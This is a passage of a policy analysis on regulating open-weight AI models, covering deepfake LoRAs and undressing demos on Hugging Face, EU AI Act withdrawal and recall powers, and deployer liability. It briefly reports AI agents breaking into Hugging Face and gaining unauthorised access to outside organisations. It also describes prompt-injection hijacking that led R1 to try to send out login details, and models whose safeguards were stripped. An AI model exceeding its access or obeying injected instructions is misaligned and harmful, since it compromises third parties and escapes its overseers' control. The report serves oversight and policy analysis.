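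Civitai gave uploaders a short period before deleting the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and some shared a program that copied them to Hugging Face in batches. In July 2025 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face. The new pages had names like "LORA" and didn't show whom the model imitated, so searching the site for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. Users went to a separate website, where they could enter the model's old name, address or SHA-256 hash and get a link to the copy.

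About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared in one archive within two months, and the reporter may have missed others elsewhere. But the models were harder to come across by chance, because people now had to know about the archive, whereas Civitai had offered them under a searchable tag. No one has published download figures for the copies, so it isn't possible to tell how much use the ban prevented.

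In this case, matching hashes could have worked, at least for a while. The archive used hashes to connect old models to new copies, which suggests that many uploaders hadn't altered the files. Civitai and the Zurich researchers both had the hashes. If Hugging Face had obtained them, it could have found unaltered copies under any name, although the uploaders would probably have started changing the files once it did.

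Hugging Face relied on reports instead. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer describes sending the company links to models for making sexual images, including one that produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed only some of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open. A year later, Transformer found one user offering more than a dozen models for making nude images of people in and around politics, including members of Congress. Most of the accounts from the earlier investigation still existed, though some or all of their files were gone.

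Sources disagree about whether the platform's own rules covered all the copies. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on "Content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost every model of a real person. 404 Media found no rule that explicitly prohibited such models unless they were for sexual content. Hugging Face's explanation of its policy, *Announcing our new Community Policy*, emphasises consent, including over how people's identities are represented. That favours the stricter reading, but the company hasn't enforced it consistently.

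Pressure from payment processors worked because Civitai depended on them and couldn't challenge them in court, as it could an official order. The resulting ban was also indiscriminate, covering two models of Vladimir Putin that 404 Media notes people might have used for satire. An authority that ordered the same ban would have had to explain why it included those models.

### Undressing demos on Hugging Face

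A newer kind of image model can imitate someone from a single photograph, without a LoRA. It edits the photograph according to a written instruction and keeps the person's face the same. In June and July 2026, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied these models and the Spaces that run them. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests.

The auditors first examined the code of the demos, called Spaces. On 25 June they collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative AI, up to 100 in each. They then used the language model GLM-5.2 to search the code of those that produce images or video for any check on what users submit or receive. In 3% of these Spaces it found a check on the output, usually a filter supplied with Stable Diffusion that blocks explicit pictures. None checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The Senate letter discussed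 below gives the number of Spaces as nearly 500, so about 15 had an output check. The audit covered only popular Spaces and could not detect safeguards that a developer had trained into the model itself.

To address that gap, the researchers next gave each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed person and a plain six-word request to show the same person topless. Seven complied. The researchers prompted the models themselves, though news reports often describe this as a test of nine Spaces. Stan (2026) points out in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

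To see what people wanted, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they stored no account details or IP addresses. In a week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. They sorted these with another model, Gemma 4, and checked a sample by hand.

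Of the submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those asked to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. That is about 650 requests, or three in five overall. Women were the targets in 95% of these. Minors were the targets in 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 50. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of all requests. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated.

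It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they didn't market the Spaces for sexual use. Someone who got an error message might have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers would have counted both requests, because they removed only duplicates and had no account data with which to count people. Users whom ChatGPT had refused were also more likely to be trying out unfamiliar Spaces. The experiment does show that many people were using ordinary-looking demos to try to undress someone, but it can't establish what proportion of Hugging Face's users do this, and it doesn't measure what people do with weights on their own computers.

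### What Hugging Face did about it

French and European authorities responded within days. Sarah El Haïry, the French High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the Commission, Arcom and Pharos, the French police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). On 30 July the Commission confirmed that it was examining the findings and cited the DSA and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). Neither the Commission nor Arcom appears to have announced a decision since.

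On the same day, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue. She asked how the company had reviewed image-editing Spaces before they went public, how many could make nonconsensual intimate images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She requested answers by 20 August. The letter was a request rather than a subpoena, so the company had no legal duty to reply, and no reply appears to be public.

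According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged to the magazine WIRED a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working to close it. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. WIRED had quoted Bouchaud as saying that the company could easily do both. Some pages promoting undressing services disappeared after WIRED contacted Hugging Face, though the magazine couldn't establish that its questions were the reason.

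Each Hugging Face Space runs whatever code its developer wrote, so the company has no fixed point at which it can read every prompt. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) reply in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that most developers use the same tool. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% were built with Gradio, a framework that lets other programs operate a demo automatically.

AI Forensics proposes testing a Hugging Face Space with a program that sends it a photograph and an instruction to undress the person. The program then uses one existing tool to check the result for nudity and another to compare the faces. If the result contains nudity and the face still matches, the Space can make nonconsensual sexual images of real people. AI Forensics built this system and found several such Spaces in August 2026, but published no error rates. It acknowledges that the system would miss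 sexualised pictures of people who are still clothed, and celebrity images made without an input photograph. The system also can't test Spaces that don't allow automated access.

This answers only half of Hugging Face's objection. It shows that the company could regularly test most image-editing Spaces and stop those that fail, but not that it could filter every visitor's prompt as it arrives. Hugging Face owns Gradio and could build a filter into it, but developers could remove the filter from their own code.

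Hugging Face's measures so far have been voluntary. A team that appears to be its machine learning and society group published a small classifier that Space developers can add to their demos. According to the *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, the classifier scores an editing instruction for the risk of creating nonconsensual intimate images. It reached an F1 score of about 0.92, which combines the share of risky prompts it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. But the test contained only 70 risky prompts, from the same sources as the training data. The classifier works mainly in English and doesn't analyze the photograph. Its page showed 28 downloads in the previous month. The group has since released a second version, *ncii-guard-v02*.

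Even if every Space used a perfect filter, the seven models that complied would remain available to download, and people could run them without the filter. The filters would still help, because many people who use a free demo in a browser don't have a suitable graphics card or the patience to install a model.

### How much a host should have to do

The case for a legal duty is strongest for Spaces. Hugging Face supplies the computers, can test a demo without reading anyone's private messages, and can end the service immediately. If it wrongly stops a Space, the developer still has the code and the weights and can correct the problem. Lawful users lose little when a demo refuses to undress people in uploaded photographs, although some would want to edit their own pictures and no filter can verify consent.

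Regulators can also reasonably require hosts to remove LoRAs of real people if the hosts can limit removal to identified files. Someone who finds a sexual model of herself should be able to have it deleted, along with exact copies under other names, and repeat uploaders should lose their accounts. Hawkins and colleagues suggest going further and requiring evidence of consent before a host accepts any model that depicts a person. That would have stopped most of the Civitai uploads, but it would also block models used to satirize politicians unless the rule exempted them.

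General image-editing models are much harder to deal with. Designers and photographers use them for ordinary work, and researchers need the weights to study how the models produce sexual images and to develop safeguards. A host liable for everything a model could do would have a strong incentive to delete any model it hadn't fully examined, and it couldn't fully examine 3 million models. Users could still get the deleted models from torrents and less cooperative sites. For general models, limiting access to people who identify themselves may be a better compromise than deletion, though it works only until one of them shares the file.

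The same difficulty arises with language models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 of them on Hugging Face in July 2026. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but objects to distributing such models to everyone. But defenders can need a model that doesn't refuse, as Hugging Face's staff did after the July attack.

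Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed for unauthorised access or malicious code. In October 2026 the company removed a model that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks, but left up other models from the same account whose safeguards had been removed. A rule based on a model's stated purpose allows general research tools to stay up, but an uploader can avoid it by rewriting the description.

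## Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

A hosting platform can remove a model only from its own site. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able since 2 August 2026 to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that doesn't comply. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K3, which excludes a LoRA that only draws one person's face.

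### Which open-weight models the Act covers

A developer can come under the Act just by uploading weights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The Act's preamble lists direct downloads as one way to do this. The Commission adds that the rules apply wherever the developer is based, so a foreign company that publishes weights but runs no chatbot might escape the GDPR but would still fall under the AI Act. The Act probably would not apply to a hobbyist with no commercial activity.

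Regulators cannot yet enforce the Act against R1, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025. According to a European Commission FAQ, the Act will apply to general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 only from 2 August 2027. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* also gives August 2027 as the start of enforcement for these models. The delay does not apply to Kimi K3, whose weights went online in July 2026.

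The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the developer's basic duties. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of them, unless the model presents a systemic risk, which broadly means that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU.

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 53) | Exempt | Applies |
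| Give information to companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law (Article 53) | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content (Article 53) | Applies | Applies |
| Cooperate with the Commission (Article 53) | Applies | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU (Article 54) | Exempt | Applies |
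| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Article 55) | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify for the exemptions in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The licence must also let people use, change and pass on the model. R1's MIT licence meets this condition, but a licence that forbids commercial use probably doesn't.

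A developer doesn't have to publish its training data to qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) reports that 97% of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data. He treats this as a mismatch with the Act's definition of open source, but it is better evidence that many of these developers may qualify for the exemptions while failing to publish the training summary that every developer must publish.

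The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common way to estimate the number is to multiply six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of training tokens. R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek gives the pretraining data as 14.8 trillion tokens:

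6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, before counting the later training that taught R1 to reason, so R1 would probably keep its exemptions in 2027. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, number of users or access to tools, so a developer that trains efficiently can't count on staying exempt.

Lawmakers had good reason to end the exemptions at this point. Outsiders can study a model whose weights are public, so some of the paperwork is less necessary, but they can't tell from the weights whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities before release.

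### From an information request to a recall

The Commission would normally start with Article 91, which lets it demand documents and information from the developer. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine even if the model complies with the Act.

The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, up to the level the developer's own employees have. It can also appoint independent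 experts and require the developer to switch off logs of what the testers do.

The Commission can test an open-weight model without these powers, but it would still need the developer's records to learn what risks the developer knew about.

The power to act on the results is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request the developer to:

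- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing training summary
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Under Article 93, only a request to reduce a risk depends on an earlier evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission ask for a withdrawal without evaluating the model first, even if the model had no systemic risk. But EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a developer could object if a smaller change would have solved the problem.

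Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Italy's AGCM ended its case against DeepSeek in much the same way.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to take a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover of €500 million or less. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of its annual turnover.

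The Commission can evaluate a model or request its withdrawal without opening formal proceedings. To impose a fine, it must open proceedings, send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. An information request restarts that period, though the total normally can't exceed ten years.

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point at first sight (prima facie) to an infringement.

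The power to impose interim bans may be the most useful one against an open-weight model, since it could stop a release before anyone has a copy. But it comes from an implementing regulation, which the Commission wrote under provisions that let it set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Article 93 of the Act does not mention interim bans, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not contain.

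### Reaching a developer with no assets in the EU

Cerqueira Da Costa doubts that any of these measures will work against developers outside Europe. A company with no European office has no local assets to seize, and if it gives its model away, it loses no sales when Europeans stop using the model. He puts the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in this group and compares them to Clearview AI, which has refused to pay fines of about €100 million from five European regulators.

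He is right that fines would be hard to collect, but these three companies are not as isolated as he suggests. DeepSeek offers Europeans a chatbot and has adapted it to satisfy an Italian authority. Moonshot sells access to Kimi through its own service. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, owns AliExpress, a shopping site with many European customers. The Commission could therefore threaten something each company values. His argument applies much better to a foreign laboratory that only publishes weights.

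For a model with systemic risk, the Act also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative there before placing the model on the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). The representative checks that the developer has prepared its documentation, keeps copies for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions (*Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*). If it suspects that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

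The representative can't alter the weights, and Article 101 allows fines only against the developer. But the AI Office could still get the documents from the representative if the developer stopped replying. It could also easily prove that a developer had failed to appoint a representative. DeepSeek appointed one under the GDPR within a week when the Greek authority insisted. However, because ordinary open-source models are exempt, the AI Office may have no European contact for a small foreign developer that publishes only weights.

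Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to enforce a final fine, and each attempt to collect it restarts the period. If the developer opens a European office or wins European customers in that time, the Commission may find assets or payments it can seize. This risk gives the developer little reason to pay unless it plans to do business in Europe.

### What the measures can do about downloaded copies

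The Act's terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the law on physical products. A manufacturer can stop shipping a faulty heater, contact the shops that sold it and offer customers a refund for returning it. For AI systems, Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as a measure meant to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure meant to have deployers return a system, take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 applies the same terms to models but doesn't explain how someone could return a copied file.

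The table lists the measures in Article 93 and their likely effects on weights that people have already downloaded. The effects are inferences from how weights spread, since no one has yet tested the measures on an open-weight model.

| Measure | Does Article 93 provide for it? | Likely effect on existing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict or end the official release | Yes, as restriction or withdrawal | None |
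| Tell users to stop using the model | Not expressly, but it could be part of a recall | Some organisations would probably delete it |
| Publish a safer version | Not expressly, but it could be part of reducing a systemic risk | Protects only those who switch to it |
| Order a hosting platform to delete copies | No, because requests go only to the developer | None, though it would stop new downloads from that site |

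New users in Europe may still be able to get a model after its official release ends. Cerqueira Da Costa notes that Meta chose not to release some of its multimodal Llama models in the EU, yet Europeans could easily get them through Ollama, a program for downloading and running models. An open licence makes this easier because others can lawfully re-upload a withdrawn model, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

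The Commission couldn't easily send an Article 93 request to people who merely upload another company's weights, because they don't fit the Act's definition of a provider. A provider is someone who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that even those who fine-tune a model become providers only in exceptional cases.

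As with the GDPR's duty to inform recipients, a developer can notify only the users it knows of. A developer that makes people log in and accept conditions before downloading would have a list of users, but it would not include anyone who got the file elsewhere. Because the Act defines a recall by its aim, a developer that made a serious effort to reach its users could argue that it had complied even if most copies stayed in use.

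Article 93 would not require the hospital that runs its own model to act on such a notice, but a public warning from the Commission would make it hard to defend keeping the model.

An order to Hugging Face would need a different legal basis. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance lets national authorities have online offers of dangerous products removed in some cases, and the AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems. But according to the Commission's FAQ, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot or one of Hugging Face's Spaces would qualify, but a weights file alone probably wouldn't, so the authorities would again be limited to sending notices under the DSA.

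### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler founded Prighter, a group that represents AI developers and that DeepSeek hired as its GDPR representative. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Some requests covered safety and security, and others covered copyright and transparency. The Commission did not name the recipients.

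On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a journalist's question about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control, and was describing the powers in Article 93, not announcing a measure. The phrase "extreme cases" was his own, and the Act requires only that a measure be necessary and appropriate. His wording suggests, however, that the Commission intends to use recalls rarely.

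OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In October the Commission demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on the 9th. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

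Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reasonably called this an investigation, but formal proceedings had not begun. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open in December or January.

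Both companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption could cover the incidents, but people familiar with the Commission's plans said the incidents might still show a failure to assess risks properly. A broad exemption would also make it harder for the Commission to intervene while a developer is testing a model whose weights it intends to publish.

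No open-weight developer appears to have faced a request under Article 93 or an interim measure, though some may well have received questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world, which could include Chinese companies. But the public cases so far concern two American companies whose strongest models are closed. The Commission could restrict their services far more effectively than access to public weights.

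Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, other groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell call on the EU to move from information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also asks for more capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. This second demand may be more urgent, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

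The AI Office will also need more than the developer's own reports to follow an open-weight model after release. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. Even if an attack were reportable, Moonshot could not report one carried out with a downloaded copy of Kimi unless someone told Moonshot about it.

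### Reducing the risk before release

A developer can't update other people's copies of a model, so any safeguard meant for every copy must be in the weights when they are published. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps with ordinary users, but others can easily undo that training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data should be harder to reverse, since someone would have to obtain the material and train the model on it.

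Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over it. This is probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot could hardly remove those skills without making Kimi worse at programming, one of the main reasons people use it.

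The result shows that the Commission shouldn't accept the removal of training data as proof that a model is safe to publish. It would also need to see how the finished model performs and how quickly someone could train the missing skills back into it. Filtering may still be useful, because a test score may not capture how much the missing material would have helped in a real attack, and filtering may work better for narrower subjects, such as making a particular pathogen.

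The AI Office also had little time to intervene. Moonshot released the model on 23 October 2026 and the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If the AI Office had considered 81% too high, it would have had twelve days to request a restriction or order an interim measure. The period for replying to preliminary findings is already longer than that. An interim measure would also have required signs of an infringement, and a high score alone isn't a sign of one. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and Moonshot could have cited the material it removed as evidence that it had done so.

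The AI Office should have more warning if developers follow the rules. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and it can often predict this before training ends. According to the Act's preamble, this notice is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Commission could use the time to test the model and agree on conditions for its release. For example, the developer could offer the model only as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, while it can still correct the model or shut it down.

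## Duties and liability of those who run the model

European authorities have power over a European company that runs a copy of R1, even though DeepSeek has no control over that copy. The company has an address and assets in Europe, so a regulator can order it to change or stop what it is doing, and people it harms can sue it.

Suppose a boiler manufacturer in Frankfurt uses DeepSeek for customer service. At first it sends customers' questions to DeepSeek's paid API. Later it downloads the R1 model and runs it on its own servers, where the model can search the company's manuals, look up orders, send emails and grant small refunds.

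### What changes when the company runs R1 itself

Customers' questions no longer go to China, so the company no longer needs the safeguards that the GDPR requires for transfers there. Christakis notes that the questions are also no longer exposed to Chinese disclosure laws. The company still needs a legal basis for handling the questions, a privacy notice and a date for deleting them.

When the company downloads R1, it also gets the model's faults. The most serious for this company is vulnerability to hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads while it works. For example, a customer's email might tell the model to forward other people's orders. In the CAISI tests that Christakis describes, DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this kind. An updated version of R1 tried to send out users'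 login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4. Newer models may do better, but the company would be unwise to give R1 unrestricted access to its order database.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models, even when run on CAISI's own machines. That hardly matters for questions about boilers, but it would matter to a school or a news site. Loading the model also carries a risk, because the official R1 release requires a setting that lets downloaded files run code on the user's computer, according to the security firm HiddenLayer.

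| Problem | On the company's own servers | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' questions stored in China | Gone | Check that the software around the model sends nothing out |
| DeepSeek training on those questions | Gone | Nothing further |
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Remain | Limit what the model can read and do, and have staff approve refunds |
| Answers that follow Chinese government positions | Remain | Confine the chatbot to boilers |
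| Harmful code in an altered copy | New risk | Use the official file and load it on an isolated machine |
| Personal data that DeepSeek may have collected unlawfully | Remains | Investigate before using the model |

### Checking how another company trained the model

If R1 contains personal data, the boiler company is processing the data of people whose details DeepSeek used in training, as well as that of its own customers. The EDPB (2024) holds each company responsible for showing that its own processing is lawful, so the boiler company can't just assume that DeepSeek complied with the GDPR.

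Opinion 28/2024 expects a company in this position to make an appropriate assessment before it uses the model. It should consider:

- where the training data came from
- whether any of the data came from a personal data breach
- whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law in making the model.

The required thoroughness of the assessment depends partly on the risk to the people in the training data. A chatbot that discusses only boilers and has a filter to stop it giving out people's addresses poses little risk to them. A company using the same weights to look up information about named people would have to investigate much more carefully.

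R1 is hard to assess because DeepSeek has disclosed little about its training data. The boiler company could search for rulings, but the Italian order concerned DeepSeek's chatbot service and made no finding about how R1 was trained. The boiler company should at least record and consider the South Korean commission's finding that DeepSeek had trained on users' prompts without letting them refuse. It would then note in its file that the data's sources are mostly unknown and that no European authority appears to have ruled on them.

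The EDPB doesn't explain whether that would be enough. If authorities accepted it, developers would benefit from secrecy, because their customers would find nothing incriminating. If they rejected it, companies could hardly use most Chinese open-weight models, since few of their developers disclose even basic training data.

The assessment also affects the company's legal basis. Companies often rely on "legitimate interests", which means weighing their reasons for using data against the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB wants authorities to include in that weighing any unlawful training, and any filters or access limits from the development stage that a later company can't bypass. R1 offers little such protection because anyone with the weights can change the model. The boiler company can add its own output filter, which the EDPB accepts as a possible safeguard, but it would have to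 show that the filter works.

Skipping the assessment doesn't automatically make the chatbot unlawful, since the EDPB leaves that to case-by-case analysis. But the company might then be unable to show that its processing is lawful, which is itself a breach of the GDPR. An authority could then fine the company or, if milder measures weren't enough, order it to erase its copy of the model. A case against DeepSeek alone could not force the company to erase that copy.

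A later ruling that DeepSeek had trained R1 unlawfully would count against a company running the model, especially in Italy, where the data protection code prohibits the use of unlawfully processed data, as the EDPB notes. The unlawful training would not matter if R1 proved to be anonymous, although the GDPR would still cover the company's customer data.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

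Under the AI Act, the boiler company has no comparable duty to investigate R1. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply only to the provider, normally the developer. The European Commission says, for example, that an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market doesn't have to verify the model's compliance.

A company that modifies the model can become its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

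R1's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴. Suppose the boiler company fine-tunes R1 on 50,000 old customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 50 million tokens, and the same estimate as before gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹

This is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The company would need about 4.9 trillion tokens of training text to reach the threshold, far more than any boiler manufacturer has.

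If the company couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission would apply a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55.

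The compute threshold could miss dangerous changes because stripping a model's safeguards takes little computation. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson defends the threshold as a way to avoid burdening the many European businesses that only adapt other companies' models.

The gap matters most for the most capable models. If someone removes the safeguards from Kimi K3, the Commission will probably still regard Moonshot as the only provider. Moonshot would then have to anticipate such a change in its own risk assessment, because the person who removed the safeguards has no duty to assess the risks. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, notes that the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant, so a small but dangerous modification could still count. The blog also predicts that more modifications will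 cross the threshold as people use more computation.

A company can also become a provider through branding. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines leave responsibility for small modifications with the original provider unless the company markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. The Commission's text is less clear, since elsewhere it limits provider status to companies that make significant changes. The boiler company can avoid the question by using its modified R1 only inside its own chatbot, but a software firm that sold a renamed R1 would need legal advice.

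Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can also become a model's provider without modifying it. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, a company that builds the model into a system for the EU market should count as its provider. That company might then have to publish a summary of the model's training data without having seen the data. R1's licence does not exclude the EU.

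### When the company gives the model a new purpose

The boiler company becomes the provider of an AI system when it turns R1 into a chatbot, but DeepSeek remains the provider of the model. Since August 2026 the boiler company has had to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

A company that used the chatbot to rank job applicants would have much stricter duties. Recruitment is one of the AI Act's high-risk uses, and under Article 25 a company that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. The company would need a risk management system, event logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment, and would have to register the system in an EU database. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

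The documentation exemption for open-source models would make this harder, because the boiler company would have to explain its recruitment system's behaviour without knowing how DeepSeek trained or tested the main component.

### Compensation for a dangerous answer

If the chatbot tells a customer to bypass a safety switch and she suffers carbon monoxide poisoning, the AI Act gives her no claim for damages. She may have one under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. She would have to prove that a defective product caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

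The directive counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats an AI system's provider as its manufacturer. But it doesn't count information as a product, so the company would argue that the customer was hurt by bad advice, as if she had followed a mistake in a book. She could reply that the software malfunctioned, or that the chatbot's answers were part of the boiler's instructions, which count in deciding whether the boiler itself was safe. Her case would be much stronger if the company had built R1 into the boiler's controls and the model had changed the settings itself.

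DeepSeek might have a defence that the boiler company lacks. The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, such as a small model published by a volunteer. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the injured person can claim against the manufacturer but not against the software's author.

It is less clear whether this exclusion covers DeepSeek, which gives R1 away but sells access to its models. Under the directive's preamble, uploading software to an open repository doesn't count as supplying the market unless it happens in the course of a commercial activity, but a company can supply something commercially without charging for it. A claimant could also point out that the preamble describes open-source software as having openly shared source code, while DeepSeek has not released R1's training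 data. If the release was commercial, DeepSeek could be liable alongside the boiler company as the maker of a defective component.

R1's release date probably protects DeepSeek from the new rules, because the model came out almost two years before they start to apply. The directive originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which left out anything launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date to 8 December. The rules would therefore affect DeepSeek only for later models. But if the boiler company launches its chatbot on or after 9 December, the chatbot can count as a new product even though it contains an old model.

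In practice, the customer would sue the Frankfurt company, which would have trouble recovering the money from DeepSeek. R1's MIT licence disclaims all warranties and liability, but this can't reduce what the customer receives, because the directive prohibits contracts that limit an injured person's claim.

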